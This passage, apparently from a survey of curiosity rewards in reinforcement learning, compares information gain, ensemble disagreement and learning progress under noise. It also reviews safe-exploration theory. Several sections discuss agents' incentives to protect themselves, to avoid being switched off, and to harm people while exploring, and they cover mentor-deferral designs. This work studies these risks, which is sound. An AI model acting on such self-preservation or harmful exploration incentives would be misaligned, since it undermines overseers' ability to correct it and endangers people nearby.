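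The formula guarantees this tie. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work out the information gain for an action that pays either 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. If the agent's belief is Beta(α, β), seeing a 1 yields

ln((α + β)/α) + ψ(α + 1) − ψ(α + β + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. Seeing a 0 yields the same expression with α and β exchanged. For the uniform belief, both come to ln 2 − ½, or 0.193. Apart from the starting belief, the only inputs are the numbers of 1s and 0s so far, so it makes no difference whether 0 stands for a block on the carpet or for broken glass.

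The other two rewards produce the same tie if the robot records only whether the object fell. With real sensors, disagreement may favour the harmful push. Suppose half of a robot's forward models predict that an object will stay still and half predict that it will move. If the block would move 5 cm across the table, the variance of the predictions is about 6 cm². If the glass would fall 75 cm to the floor, the variance is about 1,400 cm². The models are equally divided in both cases, but the reward for pushing the glass is over 200 times as large because the glass would move farther. Learning progress measured in squared error has the same bias, which the logarithmic version of Hou and colleagues removes.

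A designer can break the tie by adding a penalty for broken glass, but the curiosity reward itself still does nothing to protect the glass.

### Why a learner might protect itself

A robot rewarded for learning has a reason to protect itself if it plans far ahead, even if its reward has no term for damage. Rewards for learning add up over time, so the robot has to weigh what the next push would teach it against everything it could learn later. If it snaps its gripper, it can no longer learn by gripping. If it gets stuck under a cabinet, it can't explore the rest of the house. It also has some reason to be careful with the last wine glass, since it can study how a whole glass behaves only while it has one.

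Theorists have examined this reasoning with idealised agents. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as completely as possible, without a teacher. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) describes a version that starts with a list of possible worlds and a prior probability for each. The agent crosses out every world that contradicts its observations and chooses the actions it expects to leave the least total probability on the list at a distant point in the future.

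For example, suppose 1,024 worlds are equally likely and each useful observation eliminates half of the remaining worlds. Ten observations identify the true world. If the agent breaks after three, it still has 128 candidates at the distant point in time, so a plan with that outcome scores badly.

Ring and Orseau made their agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite the agents' programs. They also defined a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged. In some environments this agent stops exploring. If it comes to believe that an action erases its program for one step, it never tries that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless. The knowledge-seeking agent must also keep its program intact so that it can go on choosing informative actions. But it learns nothing if it never tries anything, so it has to accept some risks. Ring and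 Orseau conclude that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous" without reducing it to a survival agent.

Ring and Orseau present these points as "statements" and "arguments", with proofs only where possible. The survival argument also concerns an agent that already knows how its environment works, and so knows which actions would destroy it. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but a robot has to survive long enough for that to happen.

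This early agent was also vulnerable to noise, because it looked for observations it could not predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contrasts such entropy-seeking agents with agents that seek information gain. Noise distracts entropy-seeking agents from working out which world they are in. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a grid world with a tile that emits random signals next to the starting position. The entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the tile indefinitely, while the agent that seeks information gain ignores it because watching would not change its beliefs.

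*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines a knowledge-seeking agent and shows that it does not count noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable states, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This is the strongest theoretical evidence that one reward can both ignore noise and keep an agent out of irreversible states. However, the agent updates its beliefs exactly, in the main case over every world that a computer program could describe, and plans optimally with those beliefs, neither of which a robot can do.

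### How much future learning a robot will risk

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. A robot can toss the familiar coin, which offers 0.005 nats, or make an untried push, which offers 0.193 nats but ends all learning with probability p. It has to choose now, perhaps because someone is about to clear the table. V is the future learning otherwise available, and the discount γ makes each later step count slightly less than the one before. The two options are worth:

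- coin: 0.005 + γV
- push: 0.193 + γ(1 − p)V

The robot therefore pushes when the extra immediate gain exceeds the learning it expects to lose:

0.193 − 0.005 > γpV

If p is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the robot risks the push once V is below about 0.38 nats, roughly what it would expect to gain from first tries at two more unfamiliar objects. A robot exploring a kitchen should therefore put off the push until it has nearly finished.

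| Chance that the push ends all learning | The robot pushes if V is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19 nats |
| 50% | 0.38 nats |
| 10% | 1.9 nats |
| 1% | 19 nats |

The bottom row is the most worrying in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, even one such object at every future step would be worth only 0.193/0.01, or 19.3 nats, in total. Almost any robot in this position would therefore accept a 1% risk of destruction with each push. After a hundred such pushes, its chance of still working would be 37%.

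If nobody is about to clear the table, the robot can postpone the push. Suppose the coin is the only other thing left to learn about. Waiting a step reduces the value of the push by 1%, but the robot collects the gain from one more toss before it risks breaking. It does best to keep tossing until the next toss is worth less than

0.193 × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

which is about 0.0038 nats. It reaches that point after about 30 more tosses, and then it makes the push. Here foresight only delays the dangerous experiment.

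The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent with finite initial uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information. As the robot learns, V shrinks, and a dangerous push it has so far avoided may become the most informative action left.

### Where the protection disappears

A robot that scores only its next action effectively has a discount factor of zero. This makes the right-hand side of the inequality zero, so the robot makes the push however much it stands to lose. Many practical methods look only slightly further ahead. For example, Pathak and colleagues demonstrated their disagreement reward only over short horizons. Plan2Explore also estimates the disagreement beyond the end of each imagined sequence, but this protects the robot only if its world model predicts that a broken robot will encounter nothing new.

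Foresight also does little to protect anyone except the robot. The loss in the inequality is a loss of the robot's own future learning, and breaking one glass hardly affects that if there are eleven more in the cupboard. A robot could injure a person and go on learning as before. If it expected people to switch it off afterwards, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, but not necessarily a reason to avoid the injury.

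Quick repairs also weaken the protection. If a breakdown stops the robot for ten steps instead of ending all its future learning, the robot loses only (1 − 0.99¹⁰)V, or about 10% of V. With p = 0.5, it then accepts the gamble whenever V is below about 4 nats, instead of 0.38. The reward does not count the technicians' time or the price of a new finger.

The most serious gap is that p is the robot's own estimate. A robot cannot learn from its own experience how likely a push is to destroy it, because it would not survive the first example. It has to infer the danger from milder damage, other robots' records or knowledge its designer built in. If all its forward models have trained only on data from a working arm, they may all predict that the arm will keep working, just as they all predicted that the locked drawer would open. The estimated p is then close to zero, and the robot makes the push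 even if V is enormous.

Prior beliefs can also make an agent far too cautious. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and chooses the actions with the highest expected external reward. Leike's "dogmatic prior" assigns high probability to worlds in which any departure from a particular routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI follows the routine as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from doing so, and therefore never discovers that the danger was imaginary. A knowledge-seeking robot is not AIXI, but it also avoids whatever it believes is dangerous, whether or not it is right.

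### Fewer repeated breakages

A reward that ignores noise has one safety benefit. Prediction-error curiosity can keep rewarding a robot for smashing glasses, because the fragments land in a different pattern each time. With an information-gain reward, once the robot has learned that glasses break, the scatter is noise, much like the random tile in *AIXIjs*, and another smash earns very little. Disagreement and learning-progress rewards should fade in the same way if their estimates are good.

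How many glasses this takes depends on what the robot believed at the start. If it begins with a uniform belief about the chance that a dropped glass breaks, and every glass it drops breaks, the Beta formula above gives an expected gain from dropping another that falls from 0.193 nats to 0.137 after the first glass and 0.035 after the tenth. The robot must drop more than 80 glasses before the expected gain falls to 0.005 nats, the value for the familiar coin. If the robot instead considers only two possibilities, that all such glasses break or that none do, it learns which is true from the first glass and has nothing to learn from a second.

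A robot that already knows that glasses of one kind behave alike could stop dropping them almost immediately. But this only limits repetition. With a thicker glass, a higher drop or a tiled floor, the outcome is uncertain and the reward is high again. Stopping early also doesn't help with some hazards, such as closing a gripper on someone's hand, because the first trial does the damage.

### Agents that must try everything

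Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent explores enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible, its exploration leads to disaster.

Their theorem concerns agents that receive an external reward between 0 and 1 at every step and explore to earn more of it. Such an agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, including random ones, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position with probability 1. This standard is lenient because it considers only what the agent can still achieve, so an agent in an irreversible state counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would be better.

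The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven" and add that the results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without it.

The conclusion is that, for any event, the agent eventually either causes it or loses access to it, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or, after some time, it never again has a recurring, recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer do itself serious harm.

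The proof depends on what they call a "try everything" lemma. Take any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as leaning over the edge of a table for five seconds, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as standing at the edge. The lemma establishes that the agent will carry out the behaviour in that situation infinitely often. The reasoning, slightly simplified, is as follows:

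1. Suppose the agent leans over the edge only 20 times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the 21st lean brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent never leans a 21st time, so its experience in the two environments is the same, and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second environment, the agent therefore passes up maximal reward every time it stands at the edge. It is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

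The theorem follows because, if each lean has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 leans is under 1% and approaches zero as the number grows. One of the three authors had met the problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

A second version of the theorem covers "weakly" asymptotically optimal agents, whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's steps.

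The theorem applies to any event that would show up in the agent's observations and rewards, including an injury to a person in the room. If opportunities to injure someone keep recurring, an agent with the strong guarantee eventually does so. Unlike self-destruction, injuring a person doesn't threaten the agent's future learning, so protecting that learning gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

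Exploring by information gain does not help. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents with these guarantees, and two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by looking for information gain. (The third uses Thompson sampling, which means that it picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were the true one.) Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to yield as much information as possible over those m steps. At each step, it takes the action that an expedition prescribes with probability

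min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The rest of the time it does whatever it expects to earn the most reward. Inq has the strong guarantee as long as it does not become more and more far-sighted over time.

This may seem to conflict with Orseau and colleagues' finding that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable states. The length of the expeditions probably explains part of the difference. Inq values an m-step expedition only by what it expects to learn in those m steps, so the value of a one-step expedition doesn't reflect the loss of all later learning. Inq has some chance of following expeditions of every length, including one step.

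### Agents outside the theorem

The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no timescale, so it does not predict that any particular curious robot will break. The robot might wear out or become obsolete first. Ordinary robot software also has no guarantee that covers every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues chose this broad class of environments because they wanted to understand advanced agents in the real world, which does not reduce to a short list of fully visible states. They take the result as a sign that the difficulty of exploring safely will not simply go away as AI advances.

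An agent that gives up the guarantee can avoid this outcome. AIXI, for example, may stop exploring when it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of ½ to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start, then returning to the safe one unless the reward is 1, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

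If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and again receives nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent settles for ½ from then on. This seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues, given what happens to agents that keep trying. But if the uncertain action begins to give a reward of 1 at step 200, the agent will never find out.

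The theorem as stated also doesn't cover agents that seek only knowledge, because it concerns external reward. The safety of these agents depends on the foresight and beliefs discussed above.

### Using information gain to ask for help

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem with raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The paper's agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person or another agent that people already trust.

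Mentee keeps two sets of beliefs, one about how the world works and one about how the mentor behaves. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor act. The probability of deferring to the mentor is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{ 1, (η/m) × V(m, k) }

V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps, where k runs from 0 to m − 1. The weights add up to 1, so the formula averages over mentoring periods of different lengths. The sum keeps periods that could have begun a few steps ago so that Mentee has some chance of completing each one.

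This is nearly the same formula as Inq's, but the two agents use it differently. When the expected information gain is high, Inq explores by itself, while Mentee asks a mentor to act and learns by observing the mentor's actions and their results.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof of the first result uses the limit on information mentioned earlier: if Mentee kept deferring at some fixed rate, it would gain an infinite amount of information, which the limit rules out. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what following the mentor would achieve and would detect if its own choices were doing worse.

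The mentor does not have to be skilled or able to recognise danger for this to work. Some harmful sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out, but might not see the danger if a robot began one. The mentor must explore safely, however, and Mentee's beliefs must include the mentor's actual way of behaving as a possibility. Even then, only the exploration is safe, and Mentee may generalise badly and run into a hazard while acting on its own beliefs.

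Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in simulation on a 10 by 10 grid. Some cells contained walls, others dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and about one cell in five was inescapable and gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered it. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the inescapable cells but otherwise moved at random. All the learning agents planned six steps ahead and began with a prior that made each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or inescapable.

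Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into the inescapable cells. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The results were similar with several other random seeds.

The comparison with Inq is informative because Mentee and Inq decide when to explore in almost the same way. However, only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew every dangerous cell, which gave it an advantage over the other agents. The experiment supports the idea that a little safe guidance helps a lot in a small, static world. It does not test a mentor who sometimes makes mistakes or a world in which the hazards move.

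### Asking when an action may be unsafe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example to explain why an agent needs outside help. An agent has two actions, a and b. In one possible world, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it acts, and it cannot undo its first wrong choice. Every algorithm therefore does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

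Curiosity cannot solve this problem. If the agent considers both worlds equally likely, either action would reveal which world it is in and yield ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information, so the disastrous action gets the same reward as the other one.

Researchers usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that the environment resets after each attempt. Kosoy considers these assumptions unacceptable for expensive machinery or surgery if the designers cannot train the system reliably in simulation. The missing knowledge must come from a formal specification or a person, and Kosoy favours a person because human knowledge is often complex and partly intuitive.

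In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose any action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that is still plausible. If any of them gives the advisor no chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent lets the advisor act instead.
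3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability has become very low.

The check is pessimistic, meaning it judges a plan's safety by the worst outcome predicted by any model the data still allow. If even one of these models predicts that the plan is unsafe, the agent does not act alone. This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and that in every state it has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

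Kosoy proves bounds on the agent's lost reward and the number of times it delegates. If its planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on lost reward grows 8-fold and the typical number of delegations 2-fold. As the horizon grows, the agent therefore loses a smaller share of the possible reward and needs help less often.

| | Mentee | Kosoy's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | Any computable environment | A finite list of environments with finitely many states and actions |
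| When it asks for help | More often when it expects to learn from the mentor | Whenever a plausible hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action |
| What the helper must do | Explore safely | Never reduce long-run reward, and sometimes take the best action |
| What the proof guarantees | Performance eventually at least equal to the mentor's | A small loss compared with the best possible behaviour from the start |
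| Remaining danger | A harmful mistake while it acts on its own beliefs | A small chance of discarding the true hypothesis |

The second row shows the most important difference for a robot near a hazard. Suppose a robot has watched its mentor for months and expects to learn almost nothing more by watching. It then sees a pan of hot oil in its path. Mentee is unlikely to ask for help, because the expected information gain is low, so it relies on its own beliefs about the pan. Kosoy's agent delegates to the advisor if even one plausible hypothesis implies that the advisor would never touch the pan. However, Kosoy's setting is much more restricted. The designer must list all the hypotheses in advance and choose the algorithm's parameters for a particular planning horizon, and the proof requires the list to include the true world and the advisor's actual behaviour.

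## Simulated tests with added noise

Ensemble disagreement, learning progress and information gain would all fade for a robot with exact beliefs once only noise was left, as they did for the coin. Neural networks can only estimate those beliefs, so researchers must test whether the rewards still fade in practice. They usually train agents on several rewards in a standard maze or game, repeat the training with a source of randomness added, and compare how much the agents explore or score.

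### Noisy digits

In the simplest test, which Pathak and colleagues built from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the agent makes no decisions. A model sees a 0 or a 1 and predicts the next image. A 0 is followed by another 0, which the model can learn to expect, while a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9, which it cannot predict. Once the model has seen enough examples, a good reward should be the same in both cases.

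Prediction error failed this test because its reward stayed higher after a 1, no matter how many images the model had seen. Disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases. The models in the ensemble had presumably all learned to predict the same average of the digits 2 to 9, just as they would all predict 24 cm for the worn gripper.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a version of the same test for their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), which subtracts predicted noise from prediction error. Its network has two outputs for each pixel, a predicted value and a predicted variance σ̂². Training minimises

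(squared error) / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

A high predicted variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so it helps only where the errors stay large. The setting λ controls how costly it is to predict a high variance. The reward is then an average over all D pixels:

rₜ = (1/D) Σⱼ [ (squared error of pixel j) − η σ̂ⱼ² ]

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The worn gripper, with its noise variance of 144 cm², shows what η does. If the network predicts the variance correctly and η is 1, the robot earns −108 for each successful lift and +432 for each slip. With four successes for every slip, the average is zero. If η is 2, the value that Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose for two of their video games, the average is −144. The robot would then avoid the bottle instead of merely losing interest in it.

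On the noisy digits, AMA learned to give both kinds of transition the same reward. Hou and colleagues later compared it with their learning-progress reward over five runs. The learning-progress reward reached zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps, while AMA needed about 400. Until then, AMA gave the random transitions a higher reward, so an agent using it would have favoured them. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that differ from those in the agent's memory, and it never stopped favouring the random digits. The comparison did not include ensemble disagreement, so it does not show whether disagreement or learning progress fades faster.

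The digit test also doesn't measure how a preference for noise affects exploration. A moving agent chooses its own data, so even a brief preference for noise can make it explore much less.

### Televisions in mazes and games

Pathak and colleagues tested an agent in a 3D maze built with the Unity game engine. The agent started each episode at a random place and received a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal, in addition to its intrinsic reward. One version of the maze had a television on the wall, and the agent could change the channel to show a random image. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better with it.

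The same group also tested Atari games with "sticky" actions. At each step, the game carried out either the action the agent had just chosen or its previous one, with equal probability. Disagreement outperformed the earlier methods, although in Pong it started more slowly than prediction error. Dropout performed worse than real ensembles in these games. The paper shows the results as learning curves and doesn't give figures for the size of the gaps. Sticky actions are closer than a television to a robot's problems, such as a slipping wheel or a delayed motor, because they change what happens in the game and not only what the agent sees.

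Mavor-Parker and colleagues put their television in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid mazes. An action called "done", which otherwise had no effect, filled about half of the next observation with random values. In mazes with four and six rooms, the television greatly reduced the number of places a prediction-error agent visited but hardly affected AMA.

They then added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs. AMA did significantly better than all three rival rewards when this action was available. Without it, AMA did worse than two of them, random network distillation and prediction error in inverse-dynamics features. Its handling of noise may not be the reason, because AMA predicted raw pixels in these games, which is generally a weaker basis for curiosity.

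Hou and colleagues used a 3D maze called MiniWorld, with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. They ran each method ten times in each of three versions:

- In the noise-free version, textures and movements were completely predictable.
- In the state-noise version, one wall of the middle room displayed new random pixels at every step.
- In the action-noise version, staying idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

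Learning progress covered the most ground in both noisy versions, with 1,434 places under state noise and 1,340 under action noise. The paper's text also gives it the highest coverage in the noise-free maze, but the results caption names EDT as the best method there, with 1,276 places. The paper reports an overall average of 1,347.6 places for learning progress. If that is a simple average of the three versions, the agent visited about 1,269 places without noise, almost as many as with EDT. It also visited more places with noise than without. Noise is unlikely to help an agent explore, so chance or differences between the versions must account for some of the variation.

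In Atari tests, Hou and colleagues combined the intrinsic reward with the game's own score and added two idle actions, which showed random photographs in the noisy versions. Learning progress scored highest in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in noise-free Space Invaders lost its entire score with noise. These results are good evidence that learning progress can ignore random images on a screen, but weaker evidence about exploration, because an agent can get a high score in a game while stuck.

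### High scores inside a trap

In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

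Banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, which increased the score. As the score rose, the agent covered much less of the maze. Subtracting predicted noise from the reward made the agent explore more of the maze, but it scored poorly. The score was therefore a misleading measure of exploration, since the trapped agent scored higher. This game had no added television, so the result also shows that stochastic traps can occur in ordinary tasks.

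*AIXIjs* contains a similar case in an ordinary 10 by 10 maze, where the only randomness came from a dispenser that gave a reward three times out of four. The noisy tile described earlier, by contrast, was a deliberate trap, with so many possible signals that each one was less likely than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. The table shows how much of the maze each agent had explored after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

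| Agent | Separate beliefs about each tile | Knows there is exactly one dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Entropy-seeking, bounded reward | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Entropy-seeking, unbounded reward | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The information-gain agent did best with either kind of belief. The agents explored less when they knew that there was only one dispenser, because once they found it they had nothing left to learn. After finding it, the information-gain agent wandered at random, while the entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch it. The gap between the two entropy-seeking agents probably arose because the planning software had difficulty with unbounded rewards.

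The dispenser was also the only source of external reward. By staying there, the entropy-seeking agents earned more than a version of AIXI that was seeking reward. The thesis does not explain this result, but mentions a software error as an unlikely possibility.

### Exploring more or losing less

The clearest comparison between ensemble disagreement and learning progress comes from MountainCar, a simulation of an underpowered car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of position and velocity into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent received random readings. The table gives averages over five runs for five of the seven methods.

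| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Share of coverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |

Without noise, the ensemble explored more than learning progress did, but its exploration fell more when noise was added. One likely reason is that models tend to disagree about places the agent has never visited, so disagreement draws the agent towards them from the start. Learning progress rewards the agent only after the model begins to improve. This makes it less useful for finding new places, but the agent also gets less reward for staying with random readings.

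Some of these differences are better supported than others. With noise, the learning-progress agent's coverage varied between runs by ±14.6 points, compared with ±5.0 for the ensemble. If these figures are standard deviations, the 6-point lead of learning progress under noise is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points and could easily be due to chance. The ensemble's 15-point lead without noise is about 3.5 times its standard error. Noise reduced the ensemble's coverage by 30 points and that of learning progress by 9, and the difference between these losses is about 2.6 times its standard error. It is therefore fairly clear that learning progress loses less coverage to noise, but unclear whether it explores more than the ensemble when noise is present.

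The frozen car also complicates the comparison. An agent that tried all its controls would spend many steps standing still even if random readings did not attract it, so those steps may account for some of the lost coverage.

AMA's results show that a method can do well in its designers' tests and poorly in another group's. The television hardly affected AMA in the mazes of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, who designed it, but in MountainCar it did poorly even without noise and lost most of its coverage when noise was added. Its settings may explain some of this, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that λ needed tuning in the six-room maze. The good results for learning progress also come from the group that designed the method, so it too might do worse in a rival group's experiment.

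### Rival methods in 2026

Two papers from 2026 test learning progress and ensembles under noise, but in separate experiments. Bhaskara and Wang placed an agent in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the left half, the only part it could learn.

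| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of about 7.07. The prediction-error agent spent nearly all its time in the noisy half, and its model learned nothing useful about the other half.

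One-step learning progress did much better than that but worse on average than moving at random. This is surprising if pure noise is expected to earn no reward, as in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026). The likely cause is that the one-step method tests the model on the outcome it has just trained on, the same flaw that appeared in the earlier coin calculation.

Bhaskara and Wang's critic, which estimates how much error will remain after training, largely solved this problem. The agent using it spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level. Random movement is a strong baseline in this grid because no walls keep the agent in the noisy half. The experiment leaves out ensembles because it compares only rewards that need a single model.

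Joseph and colleagues tested ensembles, but not learning progress. They compared CIG, their correction for double counting, with six other rewards on twelve tasks, five of which had a television that responded to the agent's actions. They ran each method five times on every task. In the noisy MiniGrid mazes, CIG and Plan2Explore kept solving the task throughout training, while the scores of the methods without an ensemble fell to nearly zero. Plan2Explore's success is encouraging because its reward assumes equal noise everywhere, and a television that the agent can switch on violates that assumption.

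Without the television, the methods' ranking depended on the maze. CIG solved one maze about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In another, a method that looks for unusual states succeeded about twice as often as CIG, although it was one of the methods that failed under noise. In MountainCar, too, adding noise changed which method did best.

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards on standard tasks. They put each reward into the same kind of world-model agent, let the agent explore without a task, and then measured how well it performed tasks it had practised only inside its world model. Disagreement and CIG were among the best rewards across 25 simulated control tasks, which supports the ensemble's strong result in noise-free MountainCar. Simple prediction error did very well in Craftax,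 a game about gathering materials and making tools, so a designer who expects little noise may not need a more complicated reward.

Curiosity rewards can distract an agent even when there is no noisy television. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling (2026)*, agents explored MiniGrid mazes while seeing only part of their surroundings. Agents rewarded for prediction error in inverse-dynamics features kept earning rewards for turning around, so they turned more and moved forward less. A new approximation of learning progress reduced this effect, and its advantage grew with maze size. In mazes with six rooms, agents using it still solved the task, while agents using ordinary prediction error did hardly better than those with no curiosity reward.

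None of these results repeats the MountainCar comparison, so the evidence that noise degrades learning-progress rewards less than ensemble rewards still comes mainly from Hou and colleagues. Bhaskara and Wang show that the method of measuring learning progress matters, and Joseph and colleagues show that ensembles can work despite a television.

### Noise in a simulator and noise around a robot

Most of these experiments add noise that the agent can avoid without giving up anything useful. The television hangs on one wall, or the random images appear only after an otherwise useless action, so the agent only has to learn to avoid that wall or action. A robot with a worn gripper can't avoid the noise this way, because it needs to grip things to learn about them. Lifting a bottle is both noisy and informative, so a reward that penalises noise, like AMA's with η set to 2, could discourage the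 robot from lifting anything at all.

The added noise also has few consequences, because it usually changes only what the agent sees. Showing a random photograph doesn't change the maze, whereas a bottle dropped by a robot ends up on the floor, perhaps in pieces. Sticky actions and Bank Heist are closer to the robot's situation, since chance affects what happens next in both, but the agent can always play again.

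Easy restarts also let simulated agents collect far more experience than a robot could. Hou and colleagues trained each MiniWorld agent for 500,000 steps. A robot taking one action per second would need almost six days to do the same, even if it never broke down. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, their learning-progress agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, or about 230 days at the same rate.

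The measures of success do not count harm either. Coverage goes up whenever an agent reaches a new state, even if a robot gets there by falling down a staircase. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that a curious agent's erratic behaviour could be dangerous in robot control, and they call for extensive testing before anyone uses their method in the real world.

Hou and colleagues come closest to testing a hazard in Lava Crossing, a MiniGrid maze with no television. An agent that steps into the lava dies, and they point out that too much curiosity can lead it there. Agents rewarded for learning progress and agents rewarded for prediction error in inverse-dynamics features reached the goal at similar rates, and much more often than agents using the other methods. The paper reports only success rates, so the results don't distinguish agents that died in the lava from those that never found the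 way.

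## Simulated agents near hazards, with and without a safety constraint

Curious agents learned to avoid dying in one set of video-game experiments led by Burda, but in another set, also led by Burda, they kept going back to some of the most dangerous objects in the game.

### Staying alive to avoid a familiar start

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward and no signal that a game had ended. The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the beginning of the game. They had seen the beginning so often that their forward models predicted it well, so they earned little reward there.

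In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. When the player runs out of lives, the complete wall returns. An agent rewarded for large prediction errors therefore does best by keeping the ball in play, which also scores points. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

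This protection depends on where the agent restarts. If every death led to a new level, dying would be a quick way to see something unfamiliar. The study reports scores and game lengths, but not how often the agents died. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could score worse than agents that acted at random.

### Jumping over skulls

The opposite observation comes from the paper on random network distillation. The method uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list. The reward is the predictor's error:

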